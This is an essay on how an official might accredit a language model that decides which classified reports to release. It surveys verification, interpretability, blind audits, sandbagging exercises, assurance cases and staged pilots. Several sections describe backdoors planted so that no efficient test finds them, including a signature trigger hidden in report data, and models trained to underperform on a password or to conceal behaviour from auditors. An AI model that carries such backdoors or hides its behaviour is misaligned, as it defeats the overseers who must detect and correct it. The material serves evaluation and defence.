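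h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the network releases a message only if y is above 1.5, and the developer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest verifier tracks the lowest and highest possible value at each step. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim, because they allow both units to reach 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

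The verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the problem according to the sign of x. If x is positive or zero, h₂ is 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, h₁ is 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover the whole region, so y never exceeds 1 and the claim is proved.

The verifier can also bound each unit by a straight line instead of a fixed number. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1 without splitting.

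Any claim proved with a loose bound is still true, although the looseness can leave other true claims unproved. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that severe over-approximation can lead verification methods that use such bounds to make silly mistakes, but says the methods work well in practice.

### The scale that verifiers have reached

Splitting a unit that could be either on or off can double the number of cases, so the work can grow exponentially, as *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains. The prototype networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, have 300 ReLU units each. Splitting on all of them would give 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that splits a unit only when it has to. The solver proved safety properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which were about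 ten times larger than any network earlier methods could analyse.

Researchers now compare their tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. In the main track it settled 3,164 problems, proving 1,982 claims and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table shows the size of some of the competition's networks.

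| Network | Weights | Typical claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | The class stays the same across a region of 30 input numbers |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The output stays acceptable across ranges of five inputs |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives tiny changes to every pixel |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 |

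The transformers in the table are the most similar to a release model, because current language models are also transformers. The researchers who proposed them for the competition had cut them down to two or three layers to make verification possible, and these small networks classify only about 60% of images correctly. A release model with 8 billion weights would be more than 100,000 times larger.

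Factors other than size also make networks difficult to verify. One set of tests used six image classifiers trained specifically to be verifiable. With 1,000 seconds for each claim, the verifier α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 claims undecided, including 14% of the claims about one of the networks.

The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the fourth-place tool gave 94. Ladner and colleagues want the tools to eventually output proofs that a separate program can check.

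Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the real network rounds its numbers, so an input very close to the boundary may break the condition on one machine and satisfy it on another. A proof about a release model would therefore have to cover the numerical precision and serving software in the evaluated configuration.

### What a developer could ask a verifier to prove

For ACAS Xu, engineers can write both the region and the condition as ranges of numbers. For images, the usual claim is that a change too small to notice should not change the label. This claim suits reports less well, because changing one word can change the right decision. A report that mentions "a port official" may be safe to release, but not if it says "the deputy harbourmaster", which identifies the source. The developer also cannot give the verifier the condition that matters most, because "reveals a secret" still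 has no exact definition.

A developer could try to prove a narrower claim. Suppose a report names an informant, and the developer lists four harmless substitutes for each of 20 other words. Counting the original words, there are 5²⁰ possible versions, or about 95 trillion. A proof that the model withholds all of them would be better evidence than any test, since no laboratory could run that many. It would still cover only one report and one list of substitutes, and an insider could create a version it doesn't cover by reordering two sentences. None of the scored networks in the 2026 competition was a language model, so even this narrow proof is probably some way off.

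### Proofs that use an explanation

A proof can also cover a model's average performance over all its inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an explanation of how a model works to shorten such a proof. They trained 151 small one-layer transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, so they could run all of them and compare the result with proofs that required less computation.

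The researchers first worked out how the models found the largest number in their input. A transformer uses an operation called attention to weight each item in its input. In these models, each increase of 1 in a number's value multiplied its weight by about 3.4, and the models then copied the number with the most weight. This usually produces the largest number. A proof that relies on this explanation can check the attention and copying steps separately instead of running every combination of inputs.

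| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the model's parts separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Rely on more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The proofs that take far less work also give much weaker guarantees. If a release model had these figures, its true error rate of 0.08% would satisfy the draft requirement's limit of 0.1%, but the proof in the middle row would establish only that the error rate is at most 4.7%, or 47 times the limit.

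Gross and colleagues attribute much of this gap to "structureless errors", parts of the weights that look like noise and have no known purpose. These errors have little effect in practice, but a proof has to cover the worst way they could combine. In one variant, the proved accuracy fell to 0.0003%. The problem gets worse as the errors pass through more components, and a release model would have dozens of layers instead of one.

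Later work has extended the approach to other small models. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a formal proof of how a type of layer that the 2024 models lacked performs addition on a clock face. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reviews proofs for this and related tasks, and concludes that the main obstacle to extending them to larger models is the difficulty of writing the proofs, which people have so far done by hand. That obstacle may not last, given how quickly AI has begun to write proofs about ordinary code. The noise in the weights looks harder to overcome, because better proof writing would not remove it.

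These tasks also have exact right answers. For a release model, the nearest substitute for such answers is a set of labelled reports, and running the model on all of them is an ordinary test.

### Probes, features and circuits

As a model processes a report, each layer computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, for every token. These numbers are called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what they represent.

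A probe is the simplest tool. Researchers collect activations from texts that have some property and texts that lack it, then fit weights w and a constant b so that the score

s = w · a + b

is high for activations a from the first group and low for the rest. A probe trained on reports that mention human sources could then score new reports. If the score is high and the model releases the report anyway, the model probably registered the source but did not act on it. A probe cannot show whether the model used the information, only that it was there.

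A probe finds only what researchers have thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few parts from a large dictionary:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and nearly all the strengths f are zero for any one token. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a way to use these features to compare a model with a reference group. The researchers planted three odd objectives in models, such as promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, and trained autoencoders on the part of the activations that the reference group's features could not explain. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. However, the search was easy because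 the researchers knew which prompts triggered each objective and ranked the features by comparing those prompts with harmless ones.

Circuit tracing tries to show how features lead to an output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute for part of a language model's layers, which does similar work using a few features at a time. They then drew a graph for a given prompt, showing how strongly each feature contributed to other features and to the next token. When the model had to finish the acronym for an invented "National Digital Analytics Group", the graph showed features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feeding into features for producing D, A and G. They check a graph by strengthening or suppressing a feature in the original model and seeing whether the effects match those the graph predicts. Of the three tools, circuit tracing comes closest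 to the design description that evaluators expect from a developer.

### How much the explanations account for

Ameisen and colleagues' substitute for the smaller of the two models they studied chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, on a test that left out easy tokens. To study a particular prompt, they add a correction at each step so that the substitute's outputs match the original's exactly. These corrections appear in the graph as unexplained "error nodes". In one representative graph, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest came from error nodes.

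Circuit tracing also takes the model's attention as given. When a model answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature active on option B but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. In another example, a request for malicious software had scrambled spelling, and almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes. This is a serious limitation for a release model, because an insider trying to get a report past it would also use unusual wording.

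Evaluators study a design partly to predict what a product will do in untested cases. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examined whether interpretability tools help with such predictions. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. An AI predictor had to judge whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour, either from the text alone or with help from one of three tools that read activations. The tools were sparse autoencoders and two others that describe activations in plain language.

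None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for predictors from three companies, and after an overnight automated search for better prompts and settings. The tools usually detected both the edited concept and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The output of one plain-language tool stated the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor alter activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment, so their result does not cover methods that alter them. A laboratory could also run the edited report through the release model, but it can test only the edits it thinks of, and an understanding of the design is supposed to cover the others.

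### Blind audits for planted behaviour

Researchers can test auditing tools by hiding something in a model and asking people to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that audited the model found the hidden objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) notes that success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without this access failed. An organisation that builds its release model on a purchased base model would probably also lack access to the base model's training data.

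Anthropic later gave the task to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent succeeded in 13% of individual attempts, and in 42% when another program pooled the findings of many attempts. The agent needed both the interpretability tools and the training data search to succeed. The researchers had developed the agent on the same task, so it might do worse on a new one.

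The auditors did much worse when the other side was trying to mislead them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute with FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It gave the other three harmless but distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people, who did not know how the models had been trained, had to work out which ones were underperforming. At first they could run the models and read their activations, but not retrain them.

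After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, the auditors judged one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two underperforming models and accused all three harmless ones. They then spent another 80 hours and were allowed to retrain the models, which raised their score to two out of five, still worse than guessing. The probes had correctly flagged one underperforming model on many tests, but the distracting habits also triggered them, and the auditors could not tell which flags were correct.

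Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models, each of which had one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model and succeeded if one of its ten guesses about the behaviour was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had another AI model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though in one case they raised the agent's success from 1 to 8 of 16 runs by pointing it towards questions about AI regulation. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that tools for reading a model's internals helped auditors, but in some settings they helped less than the best prompting attacks.

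The researchers also varied how thoroughly they trained the models to conceal their behaviour. For the hardest group, the average success rate across all tools was 22%, and the tools that used the models' internals made the agent slightly worse on average. The 22% figure is probably the best guide to auditing a release model that a hostile intelligence service has altered, because such a service would also train the model to withstand an audit.

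### Estimating rare outputs from activations

Activations may also help when a laboratory cannot collect enough test reports. Supporting a limit of one leak in ten years, for example, takes 1.09 million. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how to estimate the probability that a model's top choice for the next token is a particular token, when this happens too rarely to observe. Estimating the leak rate of a release model that answers with one word at temperature zero is the same kind of problem, because the model leaks a report when its top choice is "release".

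One family of methods searches for inputs that produce the rare output and corrects for how unusual those inputs are. If the search finds none, the estimate can be zero, which would be dangerously reassuring. Another method, called quadratic logit decomposition, works on activations instead. It splits each of n activations into a part aᵢ that pushes towards the rare output and a remainder bᵢ, then combines every a with every b:

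aᵢ + bⱼ, for all i and j

This turns n real activations into n² artificial ones. With 3,000 protected reports, a laboratory would have 9 million combinations, enough in principle to detect an event as rare as 1 in 365,000. But the calculation assumes that the two parts vary independently, which is not generally true of language models.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested such methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, for outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They found that recombining activations tends to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest events. Their own method, which moves gradually towards the rare output through a series of thresholds, was less biased. But when they penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, recombining activations could still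 score better.

A laboratory evaluating a release model would prefer an overestimate, since a false alarm does less harm than an unexpected leak. But the method only tends to overestimate, so its result is not a confidence bound. Parulekar and Liu also point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted their estimates using the true probabilities, which a laboratory would not have. Most importantly, the estimate applies only to reports like those in the sample. If none of them contains a backdoor's trigger, their activations may show no sign of the backdoor.

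### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses digital signatures to prove that some backdoors escape every practical test of a model's behaviour. A signature is a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but anyone with the matching public key can check.

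Let f be an honest model. The attacker builds a second model f′ that treats part of its input as a possible signature on the rest:

- If the signature is valid, f′(x) is whatever the attacker wants.
- Otherwise, f′(x) = f(x).

The two models, f and f′, differ only on inputs with a valid signature. A tester who found such an input without the secret key would have forged a signature. If forging signatures is infeasible, as cryptographers assume, no efficient test that only submits inputs and reads outputs can distinguish f′ from f.

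The trigger need not look suspicious. A common type of signature is 512 bits long, or 155 decimal digits, and an insider could hide those digits in a table of measurements attached to a report.

A laboratory with access to the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures. The researchers therefore proved another result for a tester who sees everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to a narrower class of models, which pass their input through fixed random transformations and train only what comes after. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can efficiently tell these numbers from honestly generated ones.

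This would defeat much of the configuration management described earlier, because the records of the data and the training software would all be correct, and an exact repeat of the training run would reproduce the backdoor. The organisation could block this route by supplying the random numbers itself. The result means that a laboratory cannot assume, for neural models in general, that full access is enough to find a backdoor. It does not show that anyone can hide one in a large language model from a tester who has the weights.

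### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two of the same researchers later helped to develop a defence. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved that defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor, or limit its effect, without detecting it. Their methods use random self-reducibility, the property that the answer for one input can be computed from the answers for random inputs.

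Suppose, for example, that the correct answer is a linear function g of the input, so that g(x) = g(x + r) − g(r) for any r, and that a suspect model is wrong on 1% of inputs, including the attacker's trigger x. The user picks r at random, queries the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If the arithmetic wraps round like a clock, each query on its own is completely random, which hides the trigger from the model. The result is wrong at most 2% of the time, and the user can repeat this with new random numbers and take the most common answer.

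The defence needs no access to the weights, and it works however the attacker built the model. But it requires the correct answers to have a suitable structure, and nobody knows of such a structure for the question of whether a report reveals a source.

The example system could roughly imitate this by having a separate program reword every report and round its figures before the release model reads it. That would almost certainly destroy a hidden signature, but no proof covers this method, because rewording can change whether a text is safe to release. A trigger based on meaning, such as any mention of a certain harbour, would also survive the rewording. If the system released the original text, the rewording program would become part of the trusted computing base, because it could leave the secret out of the version that the release model checks.

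### A substitute for design analysis, or one check among several

The case that interpretability could one day replace design analysis rests largely on proofs like those of Gross and colleagues, who found that shorter proofs required and provided more understanding of the model. This is the kind of link between explanation and evidence that the Orange Book called for. If the approach worked for large models, an evaluator could receive a description of what each part does and an argument that the weights match it. ISO/IEC is open to new ways of gaining assurance, which leaves room for this approach. AI research is also moving fast, so the present limits may not last.

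For now, the evidence favours treating interpretability as one fallible check among several. Current explanations usually cover one prompt at a time and leave out much of the computation, and the activation-reading tools that Karvonen and colleagues tried did not help predict behaviour. Better tools may not remove a deeper difference between neural models and security kernels. The developer of a security kernel writes the specification first and builds the code to match, so unexplained code gives an evaluator reason to be suspicious. Interpretability starts from finished weights, where unexplained parts are normal, and an evaluator who treated all of them as suspicious would have to reject every model.

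A positive finding can still be useful. If a feature seems to respond to an odd phrase, the laboratory can put the phrase into protected reports and see whether the model releases them. Finding nothing is much less useful. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that someone has planted a backdoor. If the audit would catch a backdoor 58% of the time and never raises false alarms, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2.2%. If the audit would catch a backdoor only 22% of the time, the chance falls to about 3.9%.

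A probe may be more useful during operation than in an audit. It could check every report for signs of a human source and be allowed only to block releases, so even a bad probe could not cause an additional release. If it wrongly stopped 2% of harmless reports, reviewers would have to recheck at most 18 more reports a day, out of the 45 that the draft requirement allows.

A laboratory that wants credit for its audits should also measure how well they work. The developer could make copies of the release model, plant a different backdoor in each of several, and hand over the whole set without saying which are clean. The clean copies would show how often the laboratory raises false alarms. By the zero-failure calculation, a laboratory that found all five of five planted backdoors could still miss up to 45% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. To bring that bound down to 10%, it would have to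 find 29 out of 29.

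## Reaching an accreditation decision

The official now has several kinds of evidence about the release model, and none of them is enough on its own. The usual way to combine them is an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and states the assumptions. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written such documents for decades, usually calling them "safety cases".

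### An assurance case for the example system

Suppose the developer asks for full authority for the model to release free text from all 1,000 reports a day with nobody else involved. The top claim is that the model will release at most 0.1% of protected reports at this site over the next year, regardless of who writes them or who trained the model. The table divides this claim into five sub-claims. The evidence is invented and is better than most developers could offer.

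| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumptions | Doubt left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing leaves without a decision by the evaluated model | Machine-checked proof about the surrounding code, and signed hashes | The specification lists every exit, and the processor behaves as modelled | An exit nobody listed, such as deleted text inside a document file |
| The model releases at most 0.1% of ordinary protected reports | 3,000 protected reports from the site, with no leak | Next year's reports resemble these, and reviewers labelled them correctly | New operations, and hints that reviewers also miss |
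| An insider cannot word a report so that the model releases it | 1,000 hours of attack without a success, and a limit of three versions per report | Real attackers have no better tools and no copy of the weights | A cheaper attack that the team did not think of |
| Nobody has planted a backdoor | Training records, and an audit team that found 29 of 29 planted backdoors | A real backdoor resembles the planted ones | The training data of the purchased base model |
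| Staff will notice if any of this stops being true | Daily tests with invented secrets, and human checks of a sample | Somebody reads the results and acts on them | Slow decline, and leaks that nobody recognises |

The official should start by checking whether the top claim follows from the five sub-claims. A protected report can get out because it bypassed the model or because the model made a wrong decision. A wrong decision can come from an ordinary mistake, an attacker's wording or a backdoor. The first four rows cover these possibilities today, and the fifth extends them over the year. But no row covers a model that hides a message in its own wording. The developer could add a sub-claim about that or, more simply, forbid the model from rewriting reports. Finding gaps like this is probably the main benefit of writing the case down.

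The official will be less confident in the top claim than in any of its parts. Suppose the official is 95% sure of the first, second and fifth sub-claims, 90% sure that there is no backdoor and 80% sure about insiders. The doubts add up to 45%, so the chance that all five sub-claims are true is between 55% and 80%, depending on how much the doubts overlap. These percentages are guesses, but they show where more work would help. Another 3,000 ordinary test reports would hardly change the result.

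An assurance case can also be a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was safe anyway, because the type had flown for some 30 years. An official can reduce this risk by paying somebody outside the project to argue that the top claim is false.

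### What replaces each requirement

The official also has to compare the evidence with what the criteria originally required. The ratings in this matrix are judgements about the example system.

| Original requirement | Substitute evidence | Strength | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system invokes the mechanism on every release | Proof about the surrounding code | Strong | Exits missing from the specification |
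| Nobody can tamper with the mechanism | Access controls and hashes for the files, attack tests for wording inside reports | Strong for files, weak for wording | Wordings that nobody tried |
| Small and simple enough for complete analysis | None for the model itself | None | How the weights produce a decision |
| Formal model of the policy | A classification guide and the majority view of three reviewers | Moderate | Secrets that the reviewers do not recognise |
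| Functional specification | Stated limits on failure rates | Moderate | Which reports will go wrong |
| Design description | Probes, features and circuit graphs | Weak | Most of the computation |
| Complete implementation, mapped to the design | Training records and audits | Weak | The base model's data, and well-hidden backdoors |
| Search for covert channels | A cap on possible outputs, enforced by code | Strong for forms, weak for free text | Messages hidden in the choice of sentences to keep |
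| Tests of every interface, down to the code | A test on the site's own reports with no leak | Moderate | New subjects and very rare failures |
| Resistance at the highest attack potential | Timed attacks with a fixed stopping rule | Weak, and it ages quickly | Attacks that somebody invents later |
| Control of versions and delivery | Signed hashes | Strong | Whether the version is any good |

The strong entries in the matrix mostly concern ordinary code and files, while the weak ones concern the model's judgement. An official who counted ticks could therefore approve this system because of its file hashes. The empty entry for complete analysis matters most, because no other entry compensates for it on untested inputs.

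### Two tests with the same blind spot

A developer may argue that several weak pieces of evidence together make a strong one. That works only if they fail for different reasons.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a serious flaw. A statistical test would catch 80% of such flaws, and so would an attack test. If the two tests miss flaws independently, both will miss a given flaw 4% of the time. After two clean results, the chance of a flaw falls to

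0.1 × 0.04 / (0.1 × 0.04 + 0.9) ≈ 0.4%

Now suppose both teams worked only in English, and the flaws they miss are the ones that appear only in reports written in the second language. The attack test then misses exactly what the statistical test missed. The chance that both miss a flaw stays at 20%, and the result is

0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

That is the same as after one test, and ten more tests in English would not change it. A test in the second language that caught only half of the remaining flaws would bring the figure down to 1.1%.

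In the example system, the most worrying shared blind spot comes from the reviewers, who label the test reports, decide whether an attack succeeded and check the daily sample. A hint that none of them recognises would pass all three checks. The official should therefore pay for one check by people with different knowledge, such as the officers who handle the sources, before paying for a larger version of an existing test.

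### The same problem in aviation

Aviation also has strict software rules, and its regulators are trying to decide how to handle trained models. In 2019 two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, formed a joint committee on such models. Their presentation to US regulators, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), explains why the existing rules do not fit. For ordinary aircraft software, engineers write the requirements, design the software so that other people can understand and audit it, and trace the source code back to the requirements. People cannot directly understand the design of a trained model, and the details produced by training do not trace back to what the function needs.

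The committee's draft standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, sets requirements for performance, data quality and the development process. It treats one or more models and their data processing as a single bounded unit, much like a target of evaluation. The committee describes safety in machine learning in terms of performance at agreed thresholds and accepted error, which resembles a limit on the false release rate.

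The 2025 draft went no higher than level C, though. Aviation grades functions from level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, down to level E, where it has no effect on safety, so a developer whose safety assessment demanded A or B could not use the draft. It covered only supervised learning with weights that stay fixed in service. It excluded information security and left reinforcement learning, which is training based on rewards, to a second edition. A release model built on a current language model would probably fall outside this draft even if somebody installed it in an aircraft, because developers usually train language models partly with reinforcement learning.

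Progress on the standard has been slow. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a third issue of its technical guidance in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). The new issue adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human present, and EASA took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The November proposal provides only a general framework. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety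 Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence.

Two of EASA's principles apply well here. A tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, and a model can be left out of the trusted computing base for the same reason. EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and wants authorities to ask whether the human role is realistic. The role of a reviewer who glances at 850 unmarked reports a day, for example, would be unrealistic.

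The limit at level C may be even more useful. The committee limited how much harm a failure could do, rather than waiting for a method that would justify any use of machine learning. An accrediting official could do the same by letting a model decide on reports whose release would reveal a delivery date, and having people decide on reports whose release could get an informant killed.

### What officials approve now

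Military officials already accredit language models, but for work other than release decisions. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model to GenAI.mil, a platform for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors that already offered Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that all three are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT's approval followed months of security testing. OpenAI had announced the plan to add ChatGPT on 9 February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026).

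Impact levels apply to the cloud services that store and process data. An official who grants one accepts that the service will protect what users type into it, without having to accept that the model's answers are right. The staff who use ChatGPT for planning papers or travel forms remain responsible for the result. A release model's judgement also needs approval, so clearance at any impact level would cover only part of what an accreditor must decide.

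None of these approvals allows a model to move material out of a classified network. *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (Collins, 2026) describes automated multi-level security, in which information at several classification levels shares one system, as a priority in the service's AI strategy, though this is a plan rather than an accreditation. One contractor quoted there recommends filtering documents by their attributes before a language model retrieves them. Access would then depend on labels and ordinary code.

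The State Department has gone further than the Pentagon by accepting a model's decisions on most of the classified cables from 1998. This is a precedent for letting a model release classified material, but mistakes could do much less harm because the cables were old.

Approval can also end for reasons unrelated to test results. The Pentagon had planned to add Anthropic's Claude to GenAI.mil, but the two sides disagreed about limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. A federal judge ruled in August that these actions were illegal. A site that had replaced its 21 reviewers with a model would have had nobody to take over during those months. The official should therefore require a plan for returning to human review.

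### Utah's staged pilots

An official can take a middle course between refusal and full authority by granting authority that is narrow, temporary and easy to withdraw. Utah has been doing this with AI that prescribes medicine. In its newest pilot, the company Nolla Health offers adults a first prescription for acne without an office visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician checks a sample every week. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin. The pilot excludes severe acne and ends on 5 October 2027.

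The terms of an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, are public. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the AI may renew only the 192 drugs on a fixed list. Physicians review renewals beforehand for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000, then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Doctronic must report agreement rates and complaints monthly. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a physician. The agreement lasts 12 months, either side can end it at any time for any reason, and the state expressly does not endorse the technology. Under state law, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Regulatory mitigation agreements*, a participant who breaks the terms may be removed immediately.

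A third company, Legion, has numerical thresholds for moving from one stage to the next. The AI must agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. These thresholds are less strict than they appear, because an AI with four disagreements in 250 passes the first one even though its true disagreement rate could be as high as 3.6% at 95% confidence.

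Copying the second gate would be a mistake for the example system, because agreement above 99% on 1,000 ordinary reports still allows nine disagreements. If all nine were false releases, the model would have leaked 9% of the 100 protected reports and still moved to the next stage. The gate has to count false releases among protected reports.

Mistakes in medicine are also more likely to be noticed than mistakes by a release system. A patient with a rash complains, and a pharmacist can refuse a strange request, but an opponent who receives a secret keeps quiet. Checking prescriptions after they go out still protects the patient to some extent, because a physician can stop a treatment, whereas nobody can recall a secret once it is released.

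According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cannot grant an agreement without the agency that regulates the field. A law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology points out that the state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. An accrediting official has similar limits, since reports on a Secret network often contain information that belongs to another agency or an ally. Those owners should have to sign as well.

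### A limited licence for the example system

Suppose 200 of the site's daily reports are routine supply reports, and five of these contain protected material, such as the date of a convoy. The official could offer the following terms.

1. The model may release or cut English supply reports addressed to one ally, which ordinary code recognises by their template. It may not rewrite them. Everything else goes to reviewers.
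2. For the first 60 days, reviewers read every report before it leaves. If the model would have released any protected report, the trial ends.
3. After that, reviewers read a random 10% of released reports on the same day. The software picks the sample after the model has decided.
4. The system releases at most 200 reports a day, and at most 20 from any one author.
5. Each released report carries a note that a model approved it, so that the recipient can query anything odd.
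6. The authority expires six months after the trial, or as soon as any file on the signed list of hashes changes.
7. The official withdraws it after one confirmed leak, one attack that testers can repeat, or one week in which nobody read the sample.

The 60-day trial covers 300 protected reports, so a clean result supports a bound of 1%, not 0.1%. Reaching 0.1% on this kind of report would take 600 days, because narrowing the model's authority also slows evidence collection. At a rate of 1%, the model would leak about nine supply reports in six months, while reviewers who miss 2% would leak about 18.

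Withdrawing the authority after a single detected leak is less harsh than it may seem, because when reviewers read a tenth of the released reports, about ten leaks will have happened, on average, by the time they find the first one.

### When nobody notices a failure

The main objection to staged authority is that a model can gain approval because nobody has noticed it fail. Each stage gives the model more freedom and checks it less, so failures become harder to see as they become more likely to matter. Suppose that after the trial a new operation raises the false release rate for supply reports to 2%, or one leak every ten days. About 18 protected reports would get out in six months. If reviewers read only 5%, the bottom of Doctronic's range, they would have a 40% chance of finding none of the 18. The official would then see a clean record and renew the licence, perhaps with a smaller sample.

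NASA had this problem before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, but each shuttle had returned safely, and managers came to treat the damage as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

Utah's regulators disagree about the Doctronic pilot. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that on 20 April 2026 the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending it. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that physicians were still approving every renewal and that the second phase would begin only after the first had shown consistent safety. It also said that reviewers score each disagreement for risk, which is better than counting all disagreements equally.

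The objection is right about any licence that officials renew because nothing has gone wrong, but it is weaker against one that lapses unless the developer passes a new test. For the example system, renewal could require another 60 days of reading every report, which would take about 33 hours of staff time a day. Staff could also add protected reports containing invented secrets to the reviewers' sample and measure how many the reviewers catch. These measures would use up some of the savings. But refusing any trial would mean going without evidence from live reports that a laboratory cannot provide, and the reviewers' own leaks would continue.

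### The decision for each design

If the model only advises reviewers, the official can approve it for a year with almost no evidence about the weights, since people still read every report in full. The approval should require them to keep doing so. Average reading time should be around seven minutes, and a fall to three would suggest that reviewers are reading only the passages the model marks. The official should withdraw the model if reviewers miss more unmarked test reports than they did before they started using it.

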